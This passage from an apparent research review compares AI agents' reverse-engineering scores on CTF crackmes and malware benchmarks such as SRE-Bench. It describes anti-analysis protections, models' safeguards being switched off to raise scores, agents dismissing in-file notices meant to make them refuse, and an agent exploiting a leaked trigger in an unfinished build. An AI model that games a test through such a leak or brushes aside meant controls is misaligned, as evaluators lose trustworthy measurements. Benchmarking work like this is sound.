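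Evidence is mixed on whether reversing is harder for agents than other categories. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared agents with human teams on the same contest challenges. Reversing was among the hardest categories for agents and often took the most time and tokens, while cryptography was the easiest. Lee and colleagues found that reversing was easier than cryptography on the old NYU challenges, with average solve rates of 18.4% and 10.3%. Leaked solutions might have made the old reversing challenges easier, but the two studies also used different models, agents and challenges. Reversing scores from Lee and colleagues' live contests would have allowed a closer comparison, but they don't report them.

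### When published solutions don't help

A public solution doesn't always lead to a high score. In David and Gervais's tests, all three models did worse on the public crackmes than on the newly generated ones, even though solutions to the public ones may have leaked. This doesn't rule out some help from memory, because we don't know how the models would have done on equally difficult crackmes with no public solutions.

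*AICrypto* (2025) has a larger comparison, though only for cryptography. Of its 150 CTF challenges, 85 have official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on these than on the other 65. This doesn't rule out contamination, because contests that publish official solutions may set harder challenges, and players may have posted write-ups for the 65 without them. But it suggests that any benefit from official solutions is small enough for ordinary differences in difficulty to hide.

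### Which way the bias runs for malware

Analysts' reports on well-known malware serve as published solutions. The report on BRICKSTORM describes how the backdoor hides its strings, what it checks when it starts and which rules detect it. An agent that recognises a BRICKSTORM sample could repeat much of this without analysing the file. A benchmark built from famous malware would therefore have the same problem as one built from old CTF challenges.

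In real work, though, looking up an earlier report is legitimate. Analysts routinely compare a new file with records of known malware, and an agent that finds the right report may save them hours. For well-known families, a capture-the-flag test without web access could underestimate how useful an agent would be. But the agent may also repeat details from the report that don't apply to the new file, such as the server addresses of an earlier version.

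The bias is reversed for new malware. Nobody has published a report on it, so an agent that owes part of its puzzle score to remembered solutions will do worse than the score suggests. This case matters more for security teams, since many analysts prioritize newer malware. Many new samples fall between the two cases because they are variants of known families, so an agent may know the general design but still have to find out what has changed. None of the experiments above measures how large the bias is for malware in either direction.

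### How large the effect is

When agents can't search the web, remembered flags seem to account for only a few percent of solutions. That is too few to explain the large improvement on InterCode-CTF's reversing challenges between 2023 and 2024, unless the agents in the later test remembered far more flags than Opus 4.7 did. Searching the web is a much bigger problem. It nearly doubled the solve rate in Lee and colleagues' test, but evaluators can block web access.

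The gap of about eight percentage points between scores on old and live challenges is a rough estimate of how much all contamination might add to the scores of mid-2025 models. The estimate could be too high, because the live contests may have been harder. It also covers every category of challenge, not just reversing.

Nobody has measured how much remembered methods contribute to reversing scores. One way would be to compare scores on old challenges with scores on new ones that took human teams equally long to solve. Cybench records these times, but it has too few reversing challenges for a useful comparison.

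## How do puzzle programs differ from malware in size and design?

Puzzle programs are written to be solved, unlike malware. Even when an agent solves a new challenge without a write-up, how well its score carries over to malware analysis therefore depends partly on how similar the two kinds of program are. Size is the easiest difference to measure.

### How large the programs are

The twelve crackmes that David and Gervais generated for CrackMeBench have 36 lines of source code on average, and ten of them compile to about 14 kilobytes. Contest challenges are usually larger. The 24 crackmes from 2025 contests that Nishizaka and colleagues gave to three agents have a median size of about 111 kilobytes and range from 1.45 kilobytes to 2.7 megabytes.

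*TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Half were malicious, meaning that at least ten engines flagged them, and no engine flagged the other half. The median malicious program was 354 kilobytes and had 207 functions. The unflagged programs were larger, with medians of 682 kilobytes and 364 functions. The largest program in the sample had 49,519 functions.

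Typical malware is about 25 times the size of a generated crackme, but only about three times the size of a contest challenge and half the size of ordinary software. The sample leaves out programs for Microsoft's .NET platform, which the researchers' tools couldn't process. The ten-engine threshold also favours malware that antivirus companies already know.

Source code gives a more direct comparison. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collected the source code of 6,032 malicious Windows programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. These programs average 5,721 lines, about 160 times as many as the generated crackmes. But a few huge projects can raise an average well above the typical value, and malware authors who publish on GitHub may not resemble those who keep their code secret.

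| Programs | File size | Amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| CrackMeBench, generated (12) | About 14 KB for ten of them | 17 to 54 source lines |
| 2025 contest crackmes (24) | Median 111 KB | Not reported |
| Windows malware (500) | Median 354 KB | Median 207 functions |
| Harmless Windows programs (500) | Median 682 KB | Median 364 functions |
| Malware source on GitHub (6,032) | Not applicable | Mean 5,721 source lines |

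Some evidence suggests that larger malware is harder for models to identify. Sava and colleagues divided their files into five size groups and asked models for a verdict on each file. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 78% of the malware in the smallest group and 33% in the largest. It read only about 40 functions per program on average, so it was probably more likely to miss the malicious code in a large file.

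### Why file size misleads

File size is a poor measure of how much code a person has to understand. CrackMeBench's longest crackme has about three times as many lines as its shortest, but the compiled files differ by only 16 bytes because most of each file is fixed overhead. A 28-line crackme written in Rust compiles to 383 kilobytes.

Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) shows how the programming language affects a program's size, using a small program that downloads data and saves it to disk. The C++ version has fewer than 100 functions and is under 20 kilobytes. The Rust version does much the same thing with almost 10,000 functions and more than three megabytes. By function count, the trivial Rust downloader would look nearly fifty times as complex as the median malware in Sava and colleagues' sample. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the languages a little, because the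 C++ version relied on libraries outside the file while the Rust version included its own.

An analyst can skip library code they recognise, so it would help to know how much of a typical malicious file is library code. The available measurements are old and narrow. *Android Malware Clustering through Malicious Payload Mining* (2017) found that, among malicious Android apps containing at least one legitimate library, library code made up more than half of the average app. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017) reports that 30% of the functions in one malware family, Lollipop, came from the compiler. If half of the median Windows sample's 207 functions were library code, an analyst would still have about a hundred to consider.

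Some malware authors also pad their files to make them larger, which can make a simple program look like a big one. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes padding as a well-established way to avoid analysis, since large files are harder to process.

Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reports the same paper's size comparison with ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million pictures that takes up 17 gigabytes when the pictures are shrunk. But the paper's example of a larger file is a video game of over 40 gigabytes, which isn't malware and probably consists mostly of artwork and sound. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that most programs are much smaller but say files of this size turn up regularly on real networks. The largest of Sava and colleagues' 1,000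 programs was 141 megabytes.

A better argument from Raff and colleagues is that a program constantly jumps from one place to another, so two instructions that run one after the other may be far apart in the file. This hardly matters in a 36-line crackme, because a model can read the whole program at once. In a program with thousands of functions, the model has to decide where to look next, which a small puzzle barely tests.

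### What a guaranteed solution tells the solver

A puzzle's author promises that there is an answer and that the player can reach it. This narrows the search considerably. Suppose a picoCTF challenge contains a block of scrambled data that starts with the bytes 0x2A, 0x33 and 0x39. Every picoCTF flag starts with "picoCTF{", so the player can guess that the block is the flag and XOR its first bytes with the codes for p, i and c:

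```
0x2A ^ 0x70 (p) = 0x5A
0x33 ^ 0x69 (i) = 0x5A
0x39 ^ 0x63 (c) = 0x5A
```

The same value comes out three times, so the key is almost certainly 0x5A. The player can now decode the rest of the flag without reading any of the program's instructions.

A malware analyst who finds the same bytes doesn't know whether they are a server address, part of a compressed picture or junk. The analyst can try a similar guess, for example that the block contains a web address starting with "http". If that fails, the block may use another cipher or contain no hidden data, whereas a player whose guess fails still knows there is a flag to find.

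Because a puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution, players can also catch some of their own mistakes. If a player reads a check as requiring the first character to be both a letter and a digit, no password could pass, so the player must have misread the code. A malware analyst can't reason this way, because malware often contains code that can never run. When Li and colleagues ran an automatic checker on malware written in C and C++, dead code was the second most common type of flaw it found, and conditions that are always false were also among the ten most common.

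A crackme usually has one check that matters, and the solver can find it by tracing the word "Correct". Anything off that path is safe to ignore, which is partly why the experts in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment could leave so many blocks unopened. Malware may do several things that an analyst has to report, and a skipped function could hold a second way for the intruders to get in. Reading only the largest functions doesn't solve this, because in Sava and colleagues' programs the largest tenth contained a median of only 26% of the calls to outside code, such as the operating system. In their instructions, they warn the model that failing to find a capability doesn't prove that the program lacks it.

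Solvers often receive hints as well. Nishizaka and colleagues told the agents that they had a CTF challenge and should get the flag. CrackMeBench states whether the answer is a password, a file or a keygen. Some of its titles are also hints, since the public crackme *XOR* involves XOR and *FlipVM* contains a virtual machine, a small interpreter for invented instructions. Titles may not help strong agents much, because when Benkraouda and colleagues renamed challenges, agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before. However, an agent given a renamed challenge still knows that there is a flag.

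The puzzles used in tests also come with everything needed to solve them. Nishizaka and colleagues chose only challenges that agents could solve without contacting a server, and Turtayev and colleagues dropped tasks that relied on internet resources that no longer existed. An analyst can't exclude a malicious file just because it depends on outside resources. Malware may download its main component after it starts, and *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a paper on a malware detector that examines files without running them, notes that such a component can't be seen in the file itself. Malware is often active only briefly, so the server may no longer respond by the time the analyst looks, and the component may be permanently lost.

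The correct finding may then be that it's impossible to tell from this file what the malware went on to do. Flag scoring can't give credit for that finding. Nishizaka and colleagues told agents to reply "FLAG_NOT_FOUND" if they weren't certain, which discourages guessing. But every challenge had a flag, so that reply could only count as a failure.

Even basic questions about a malicious file may have no agreed answer. Raff and colleagues note that skilled experts can disagree about how to label a file. Li and colleagues submitted compiled malware to VirusTotal and processed the results with standard labelling tools, which gave a family name to only 9.6% of the programs.

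### How protection stops agents

Puzzle authors and malware authors both use anti-analysis protection, such as packing and obfuscation. Nishizaka and colleagues studied how this protection affects agents, using 24 crackmes from 15 international contests, all for ordinary 64-bit Linux. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro through its website. The agents had internet access, but the researchers discarded any run that opened a published solution.

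They describe an agent's work as a loop of observing the program, comprehending what it does and planning the next step. They then group protections by their effect:

- Concealment withholds information, for example by keeping code scrambled until it runs or by reacting to a debugger. It mainly disrupts observation.
- Complication makes the code harder to understand, for example by moving the check into a custom virtual machine. It mainly disrupts comprehension.
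- Misdirection supplies false clues, such as a decoy function or constants that belong to a different cipher. It also mainly disrupts comprehension, because the agent forms the wrong theory.

Concealment often only slowed the agents down. They reached the hidden code in both packed challenges but solved only one of them. One challenge was so hard to debug that no agent found a workable way to observe it, and no human team solved it during the contest either.

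When the code was too complicated to read directly, agents tended to use standard solver tools, even when these didn't suit the program. But custom virtual machines were less of an obstacle than one might expect. Eight challenges had one, and at least one agent solved six of them by writing its own program to run or translate the machine's invented instructions.

The three agents' solve rates ranged from 58% to 79%. Removing the decompiler made little difference. Claude Code solved two more challenges without it, and Codex solved the same number. Regrouping the published results by type of protection shows where the agents failed. The figures for Claude Code and Codex come from the runs with a decompiler.

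| Protection | Challenges | Claude Code | Codex CLI | ChatGPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concealment only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Complication only | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Misdirection, alone or with complication | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Concealment with complication | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One of the five challenges in the last row also uses misdirection. With a decompiler, neither Claude Code nor Codex solved any of the five. Combining protections may be especially effective because an agent that struggles to observe a program also has less to reason from. But these challenges were also hard for people. At most 5.2% of active teams solved any one of the four with available contest results. The challenge designers may have put the most protection into their hardest puzzles.

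### Do malware authors use the same protections?

All three effects occur in malware, but the mix seems to be different. Only two of the 24 contest crackmes (8%) were packed, while a third had a custom virtual machine. Sava and colleagues found that at least 29% of the malware in their test set used a packer, protector or installer. The figure for harmless programs was 33%, which supports Zeltser's warning against treating packing as a sign of malice. They don't count custom virtual machines separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether malware uses them as often as the crackmes do.

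Other studies describe simpler forms of protection in malware. Li and colleagues found that malware from 2021 to 2025 often looks up operating-system functions only while it runs, which makes it harder to tell from the file what the malware does. The 2017 Android study found that 29% of malware families placed their malicious code under trusted names such as com.google, a much cruder form of misdirection than a disguised cipher.

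Agents that can reverse engineer an invented instruction set may thus have shown more skill than most malware requires, but the evidence on whether they can handle common wrappers comes from only two examples. These comparisons are rough because the contest crackmes run on Linux and Sava and colleagues' malware runs on Windows, where the tools for protecting and analysing programs are different.

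The agents' reliance on published standards is a weakness that probably carries over to malware. One contest challenge used an open-source interpreter with scrambled instruction codes. Every agent failed it because they relied on the standard codes, while human solvers could compare the program with the public source. Raff and colleagues report that operating systems don't always follow the published specifications for program files, and that malware authors exploit the differences. An agent that trusts the specification could misread such a file.

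### When the puzzle is harder than the malware

A short program can be very hard to analyse. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) took a crackme a few dozen lines long and produced versions with different combinations of obfuscation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover the password by static analysis. It solved the unprotected version in under two minutes for $0.43.

| Obfuscation | Versions tested | Solved |
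|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 |

Every version contained the same algorithm and the same password, so the number of source lines is almost no guide to how hard each was to solve. A second copy of Opus supervised the runs and stopped those that seemed stuck, typically after they had cost between $2 and $6. Elastic Security Labs thinks the model could have solved more versions with a larger budget and some guidance, but that the expense would make it impractical to analyse many such files automatically.

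Some puzzles are hard in ways that have no obvious counterpart in malware. Four of Nishizaka and colleagues' crackmes hide a pen-and-paper logic puzzle, such as Kakuro, a kind of crossword with numbers. All three agents solved all four, including one that only 2.1% of active human teams had solved. The researchers suggest that the agents recognised the puzzles from their training. There is no reason to put a logic puzzle in malware, so these results reveal little about malware analysis, although the four crackmes make up a sixth of the test.

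Much malware is quite simple. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) finds that malware projects often define only one to five functions, most of which take few or no arguments, and that many are little more than a flat script. These counts come from source code, so they aren't directly comparable with Sava and colleagues' median of 207 functions, which covers every function their tools recovered from a compiled file, including library code. As Microsoft's downloader shows, a few functions in the source can become thousands in the finished program. The 2026 study also notes that more complex malware overlaps in size with larger harmless projects, so the simple cases don't represent all malware.

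Malware authors also copy from one another. Li and colleagues found functions from viruses and worms written around 2000 in many other kinds of malware from the next two decades. Some authors kept the original function names. Of the 68 families in the 2017 Android study, 27 had only one version of the malicious code. An agent that recognises reused code can skip much of the analysis of malware, but contest puzzle authors usually try to come up with something new.

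*The MalSource Dataset* (2018) found that malicious code had become more complex over four decades. The newer programs in Li and colleagues' collection average 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in MalSource, but their functions contain more branches. Raff and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one program in detail. The hardest contest puzzles reach the lower part of that range, since the fastest team on one Cybench task took almost 25 hours.

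Some puzzle authors deliberately imitate malware. David and Gervais write that agents in AgentRE-Bench, a small reversing benchmark, must reconstruct malware-like network protocols and server infrastructure. Google's FLARE team of malware analysts runs Flare-On, an annual reversing contest, and bases many of its challenges on techniques found in malware. Success at Flare-On would be better evidence of skill with malware than success at picoCTF, because players face more of the code and protections that malware uses. But Flare-On's organisers promise a flag at the end of each challenge, so even the hardest puzzles don't test whether an agent can tell when it has found everything that matters.

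## What do models score on large, private, protected programs?

SRE-Bench closes several of the gaps between puzzles and malware. Spence and colleagues released it in August 2026 after reverse engineers spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs for it. The programs average 16,900 lines of source code, about 470 times the length of CrackMeBench's generated crackmes and three times the average for the malware that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub. None of the 19 derives from a public project, so neither the source code nor a write-up can have been in a model's training data.

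The programs belong to five domains:

| Domain | Program | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Client for an invented encrypted protocol | Write a driver that takes a live server through the protocol's stages |
| File format | Compressor supplied without a decompressor | Write a decoder that recovers six archives exactly |
| Game | Dungeon game with 20 floors | Trigger six hidden behaviours that the manual doesn't mention |
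| Malware | Harmless imitation of a malicious Linux program | Write a tool that undoes what the program did |
| Firmware | Software for a fictional secure chip | Take control of the chip in six steps |

Each domain has one program in C, one in C++, one in Rust and, except for firmware, one in Go. The researchers compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in eight ordinary ways and eight protected ways, and each of the three firmware programs in two ways, which makes 262 variants. Each variant has six automatically gradable tasks, for a total of 1,572.

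### A task without a flag

The malware programs show how these tasks differ from finding a flag. In a sandbox, each one imitates six kinds of malicious behaviour: posing as a legitimate process, making sure it starts again, mining cryptocurrency, encrypting files for ransom, contacting a command-and-control server and spreading to other machines. It does no harm, because it changes files only inside the sandbox and its network traffic never leaves the machine.

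The agent has to write a tool that cleans up after six malware behaviours, and it gets one point for each behaviour that the tool deals with completely. For example, the malware adds a block of commands to a settings file that the shell reads when it opens, to make sure the malware starts again. The tool must delete that block, keep the user's own commands and leave nothing that could bring the malware back. Deleting the whole file earns nothing, because it would also destroy the user's commands.

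The grader adds harmless files to a clean sandbox, including some that closely resemble the malware's, and records their state. It then lets the malware infect the sandbox, runs the agent's tool and checks the result. The malware's file names, locations and keys depend on a secret that changes every time, so a tool that relies only on a list of names the agent saw earlier will fail. The agent has to work out how the malware produces those names, much as a keygen has to reproduce the calculation behind a serial number.

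SRE-Bench gives the agent no score during a run, so the agent has to judge for itself when the job is done, as an analyst with an unknown file does.

The researchers also looked for shortcuts by letting agents attack unfinished versions of the tasks. In one early build, the name of a hidden behaviour was still in the file as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for it. The researchers removed the text and added a check that stops any build with a similar leak.

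### Protection without a branch to patch

Spence and colleagues wrote 44 protection components for SRE-Bench, and believe that more than half have no public equivalent. Many of the components use the result of a check, such as whether a debugger is attached, as part of the key that decrypts the program's code. If a debugger is attached, the key is wrong and the code decrypts to nonsense. An ordinary program that detects a debugger takes a branch and exits, and a solver can patch that branch as they would patch the password check in a crackme. SRE-Bench's protected programs have no such branch to patch, and the failure doesn't reveal which check caused it.

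Some variants decrypt only one small page of code at a time and encrypt it again when it is idle. This makes it harder to copy the code from memory after the program unpacks itself. Half of the protection settings also fetch a new key from a licence server on every run. An analyst who reads memory continuously over a long run could still collect most of the program, and the researchers don't claim that the protection is unbreakable.

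### The first results

In the August tests, five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a shell. Through the shell, they could use Ghidra, gdb, angr and other standard tools. Each model used its highest reasoning setting and had one run per variant, limited to 500 steps and six hours.

| Model | Graded runs | Average share of the six tasks | Fully solved | Scored zero | Cost per run |
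|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | 16.1% | $42.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | 46.1% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.1% | 3.8% | 56.5% | $17.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 7.6% | 0.9% | 73.4% | $13.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 3.4% | 0% | 82.8% | $26.60 |

GPT-5.5's high score on small puzzles didn't carry over to large private programs. It solved 11 of CrackMeBench's 12 generated crackmes (92%) with a limit of five minutes each, but fully solved only 3.8% of these variants with six hours each.

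Of Sol's 254 graded runs, 80 solved all six tasks, 41 solved none and the other 133 solved one to five. If each program had only a single flag at the end, those 133 runs would have received no credit.

Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SRE Bench* (2026), breaks results down by domain. Each domain has 64 variants except firmware, which has six.

| Domain | Sol, average tasks solved (of 6) | Sol, fully solved | Opus 5, fully solved | GPT-5.5, fully solved |
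|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4.42 | 66% | 38% | 11% |
| File format | 4.16 | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| Game | 3.52 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 2.06 | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Firmware | 5.00 | 83% | 67% | 33% |

Malware was Sol's weakest domain by a wide margin in average tasks solved, but games were its weakest in full solutions, because no model found all six hidden behaviours in any game variant. The 64 malware variants are builds of only four programs, so they are much weaker evidence than 64 separate pieces of malware would be.

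### What made the programs hard

To separate the effects of size and secrecy, Spence and colleagues gave Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs: a private program of about 1,100 lines, a version of the widely used public compressor gzip with about 200 lines changed, and one of SRE-Bench's large private compressors. Each program came in the same eight unprotected builds.

| Program | Sol, fully solved | GPT-5.5, fully solved | Sol, cost per run | GPT-5.5, cost per run |
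|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and private | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | $1.60 |
| Public gzip, modified | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | $2.78 |
| Large and private | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45 | $24.37 |

The small program is good evidence that size matters, because it was private and still wasn't hard. The gzip result is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that models recognise gzip and so can skip much of the analysis. This is plausible, but gzip also uses a simpler method than the large compressor, which combines six modified algorithms with error correction. Testing models on a private program as simple as gzip would show how much of the difference comes from recognition. These runs seem to be separate from the main test, since GPT-5.5 fully solved three builds here but none of the 64 file-format variants on the leaderboard.

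In August, with the other build settings fixed, protection cut Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50 and Opus 5's from 3.07 to 0.33. Sol did best on the settings that decrypt the whole program at the start, as we would expect if it was copying decrypted code from memory.

Removing the names of functions and variables also lowered scores, by about half a task on average for Sol and from 2.53 tasks to 1.14 for GPT-5.5. Compiler optimisation lowered Sol's score by only 0.08 tasks, and the extra library code from static linking lowered it by 0.04. The small effect of static linking is encouraging for work on malware such as BRICKSTORM, whose original samples are statically linked. It also casts some doubt on the idea that library code explains the models' trouble with CrackMeBench's Rust and Go keygens, although Sol scored lower on SRE-Bench's Rust and Go programs than on its C programs.

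DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that hosts the project's page, suggests that compiler optimisation affects agents little because they match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. The result doesn't settle this, because an agent that understood the code well would also cope with different arrangements of the same instructions. Agents' lower scores when names are missing are better evidence that they rely on readable clues, but human analysts use those clues too.

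### Why malware scored lowest

Vals AI publishes the score, cost and number of steps for each of Sol's graded runs. Averaging those scores separately for plain and protected programs shows where the malware marks went:

| Domain | Sol, unprotected (average of 6) | Sol, protected (average of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| File format | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Game | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Malware | 3.7 | 0.5 |

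Without protection, malware was only slightly harder for Sol than the games. With it, 27 of the 32 malware variants scored zero.

Protection may hurt more in malware tasks because the agent receives only the program, whereas tasks in the other domains come with recorded network traffic, a game manual, sample archives with their passwords, or a console connected to the chip. An agent can also test a decoder by compressing its own file and trying to recover it, but it has no equally simple way to find out what the malware grader will accept as clean. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving agents more material for the malware tasks.

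The marking is also severe. A tool that removes a malicious file but leaves the instruction that will recreate it earns nothing for that behaviour. If the tool damages anything that was in the sandbox before the infection, it loses all six points. That penalty is reasonable for a cleanup tool, because in real work such a mistake could destroy a customer's data. But it makes the score a poor measure of how much the agent understood, since an agent could understand most of the malware and still score zero because of one careless deletion.

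This rule might explain some odd results. Sol fully solved one C++ malware variant in 106 steps for $12.49, but scored zero on another after 79 steps and $9.13. The two builds differed only in compiler optimisation, which hardly affects Sol's scores elsewhere. Seven of the 32 unprotected malware variants scored zero, and six of those were in Go. The leaderboard gives scores without reasons, so we can't tell whether these tools damaged a file, crashed or missed every behaviour.

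A short, cheap run doesn't mean that something went wrong. The cheapest of Sol's 64 malware runs cost $7.47 and solved all six tasks. Some failed Go runs were fairly long, including one that took 180 steps and cost $28.60. Sol's best result on an unprotected Go variant was five tasks out of six. That run took 201 steps and was the most expensive of its unprotected malware runs. Sol may have stopped too early on the other unprotected Go runs.

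Developers' safety filters are another possible cause, because a request about malware can look like a request for help with an attack. Spence and colleagues report that some runs produced no gradable result, either because the model refused on security grounds or because the run exceeded the amount of text the model can handle. They leave these runs out of their averages, while Vals AI counts them as zeros. Comparing the two sets of averages shows that Sol's eight ungraded runs were six protocol runs, one game run and one firmware run, so refusals that ended a run can't explain its malware score.

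All six of Opus 5's ungraded runs were on malware, and refusals may well be the reason. Even if it had solved every task in those runs, its malware average would have risen only from 0.31 to about 0.9 out of 6, which would still be its lowest average in any domain. Malware was also GPT-5.5's worst domain, and GPT-5.5 had no ungraded runs.

Unclear instructions probably lowered some scores. In later tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the researchers added one sentence to the malware task explaining how the grader marks cleanup. Opus 5.5's success rate across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Malware makes up about a quarter of the variants, so if the entire gain came from malware, the success rate there rose by roughly 24 percentage points. The same sentence raised the overall score of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, by only 0.6 points.

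### Why OpenAI reports a higher score for the same model

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, reported far higher scores. Astra fully solved 88.0% of the variants in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The announcement also reported a single-attempt score of 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 31.5% in the first tests.

Spence and colleagues include both sets of results in a late-September revision of their paper, which adds co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give Sol's higher score as 55.8%, presumably a rounding difference. The conditions were different:

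| | First tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent | Codex, OpenAI's own agent |
| Limits | 500 steps and six hours | Neither limit |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Attempts per variant | 1 | 4, with the average reported |
| Sol, fully solved | 31.5% | 55.8% |

Some of these differences can't account for much of the gap. Counting the eight ungraded runs as failures lowers Sol's first score only to 30.5%. Sol used its highest reasoning setting in both tests. Averaging four attempts gives the model no extra chance to succeed. The step limit doesn't seem to have mattered either, because Sol's longest graded run took 472 steps.

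That leaves the harness, the safeguards and possibly the time limit. Codex can summarise earlier work when a session grows too long, which would help with programs of this size. GPT-5.4 also recovered more flags on CREBench after Chen and colleagues moved it to Codex. But nobody has published a test that varies the harness and the safeguards separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

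The announcement's comparison table can mislead for the same reason. It lists Astra at 88.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, which matches Opus 5's score in the first tests, with the simple harness and the safeguards on. Opus 5.5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 82.1% when Anthropic tested it in the company's own Claude Code harness, without the original limits and with the clearer malware instructions.

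### What changed within two months

The later tests lead to a different conclusion about which programs are hard. The table shows the percentage of variants each model fully solved in a single attempt, averaged over the languages.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 94% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| File format | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
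| Game | 13% | 68% | 54% | 5% |
| Malware | 20% | 88% | 84% | 8% |
| Firmware | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All variants | 55.8% | 88.0% | 82.1% | 53.9% |

Sol did much better on protocols and file formats than it did in August, but it still solved only a fifth of the malware variants. The safeguards were off, so they can't be the main reason Sol did worse on this malware than on the protocols.

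Sol and Mythos 5.1 have nearly the same overall score, but Sol solved malware variants two and a half times as often. Mythos 5.1 solved almost every protocol and file-format variant, yet failed more than nine in ten malware variants. So even within one benchmark of large private programs, success in one domain can be a poor predictor of success on malware.

Malware and protection were no longer especially hard for Astra. It solved 88.7% of the unprotected variants outside firmware and between 83% and 91% under each of the eight protection settings. Sol's solve rate fell from 64% without protection to between 44% and 50% with it. By September, the August conclusion that nearly every model fails on protected programs was out of date.

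Astra also used fewer tokens than Sol to reach a similar score. At its lowest reasoning setting, it solved 52.3% of the variants and wrote about 21,000 tokens per attempt, while Sol solved 55.8% and wrote about 242,000. Astra wasn't fully reliable even at its highest setting, where it solved 69 of the 262 variants on some of its four attempts but not on others.

### Refusals in the newer public runs

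Spence and colleagues also ran Astra in the simple harness with its safeguards on. It averaged 5.73 of the six tasks on the protected variants, but only 88 of those 128 runs produced a graded result. None of the 88 was a game, Astra's weakest domain in OpenAI's own tests. Leaving out ungraded runs can inflate a model's average if the missing runs are mostly on hard tasks.

Safeguards may also lower a score without stopping the run. A model could decline one necessary step and still submit an answer, which the grader scores as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only about 0.3 tasks on protected variants in the simple harness. Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, fully solved between 50% and 53% of them in Anthropic's harness. Because the harnesses also differed, safeguards may account for only part of this gap.

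Tests without safeguards are the better measure of what a model can do, but a security team choosing a product needs results with the safeguards on. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said it would loosen the safeguards for malware analysis in the following weeks through Daybreak, its access programme for defenders.

Developers may also try to make AI agents refuse by adding notices to a program asking them not to reverse engineer it. Spence and colleagues tried this, but Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices at once, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code. The researchers turned the notices off for the benchmark, so they didn't affect the scores.

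### What SRE-Bench still lacks

SRE-Bench is closer to real malware than crackmes are in size, secrecy and protection, but its four malware programs are imitations written by its creators. They appear to share one design, with the same six behaviours implemented in four languages. They run only on Linux and use a custom protection system that ordinary malware is unlikely to have. An agent that does well on them may not be able to handle an old Windows program in which half the code is copied and the rest is broken.

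The known answers also make the job easier. Every program comes with a private solution that scores six out of six, so the researchers know the tasks are possible. In the malware task, the agent knows from the start that there is something to clean up. It never has to decide whether an unfamiliar file is harmless, identify a known malware family or say that the file doesn't contain enough evidence. It also doesn't write detection rules or a report with a stated level of confidence, and it loses no marks for a false explanation if the cleanup tool works.

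SRE-Bench is useful because its programs are secret, but they may not stay secret, since developers presumably needed copies to run their own tests. The programs may also be too easy now, as Astra and Opus 5.5 solve nearly every variant within four attempts. New programs would keep the test difficult and guard against leaks, but the first 19 took more than 5,000 hours to write.

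## How do models perform on real malware and hidden malicious code?

SRE-Bench's malware programs are imitations, but other researchers have tested models on malware that attackers have used, or on ordinary software with malicious code hidden in it. These tests cover very different amounts of an analyst's job, from answering multiple-choice questions about a sandbox's report to deciding whether an unfamiliar file is malicious.

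### Reading a sandbox report

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five developers on 609 questions about real Windows malware. The team, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, chose ransomware, programs that steal passwords, remote-access tools, and programs that disable or evade security software. They ran the samples in CrowdStrike's sandbox, which recorded the processes each one started, the files involved and the network traffic. The language model Llama 3.2 drafted questions and answers from these records, and security experts checked every question and edited where necessary.

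The model receives the sandbox report and a list of options, several of which may be correct. It gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no wrong one. If the correct options are A, C and D, a model that picks only A and C scores zero. Deason and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score. This is the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. Picking A and C would then score two thirds.

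Under the strict rule, the models answered 23% to 34% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 0.6% to 4.3%, depending on how many options the guesser picks. These figures come from the November 2025 revision of the paper. A team at Microsoft had found a bug in the malware test's code, so scores from the original September version are out of date.
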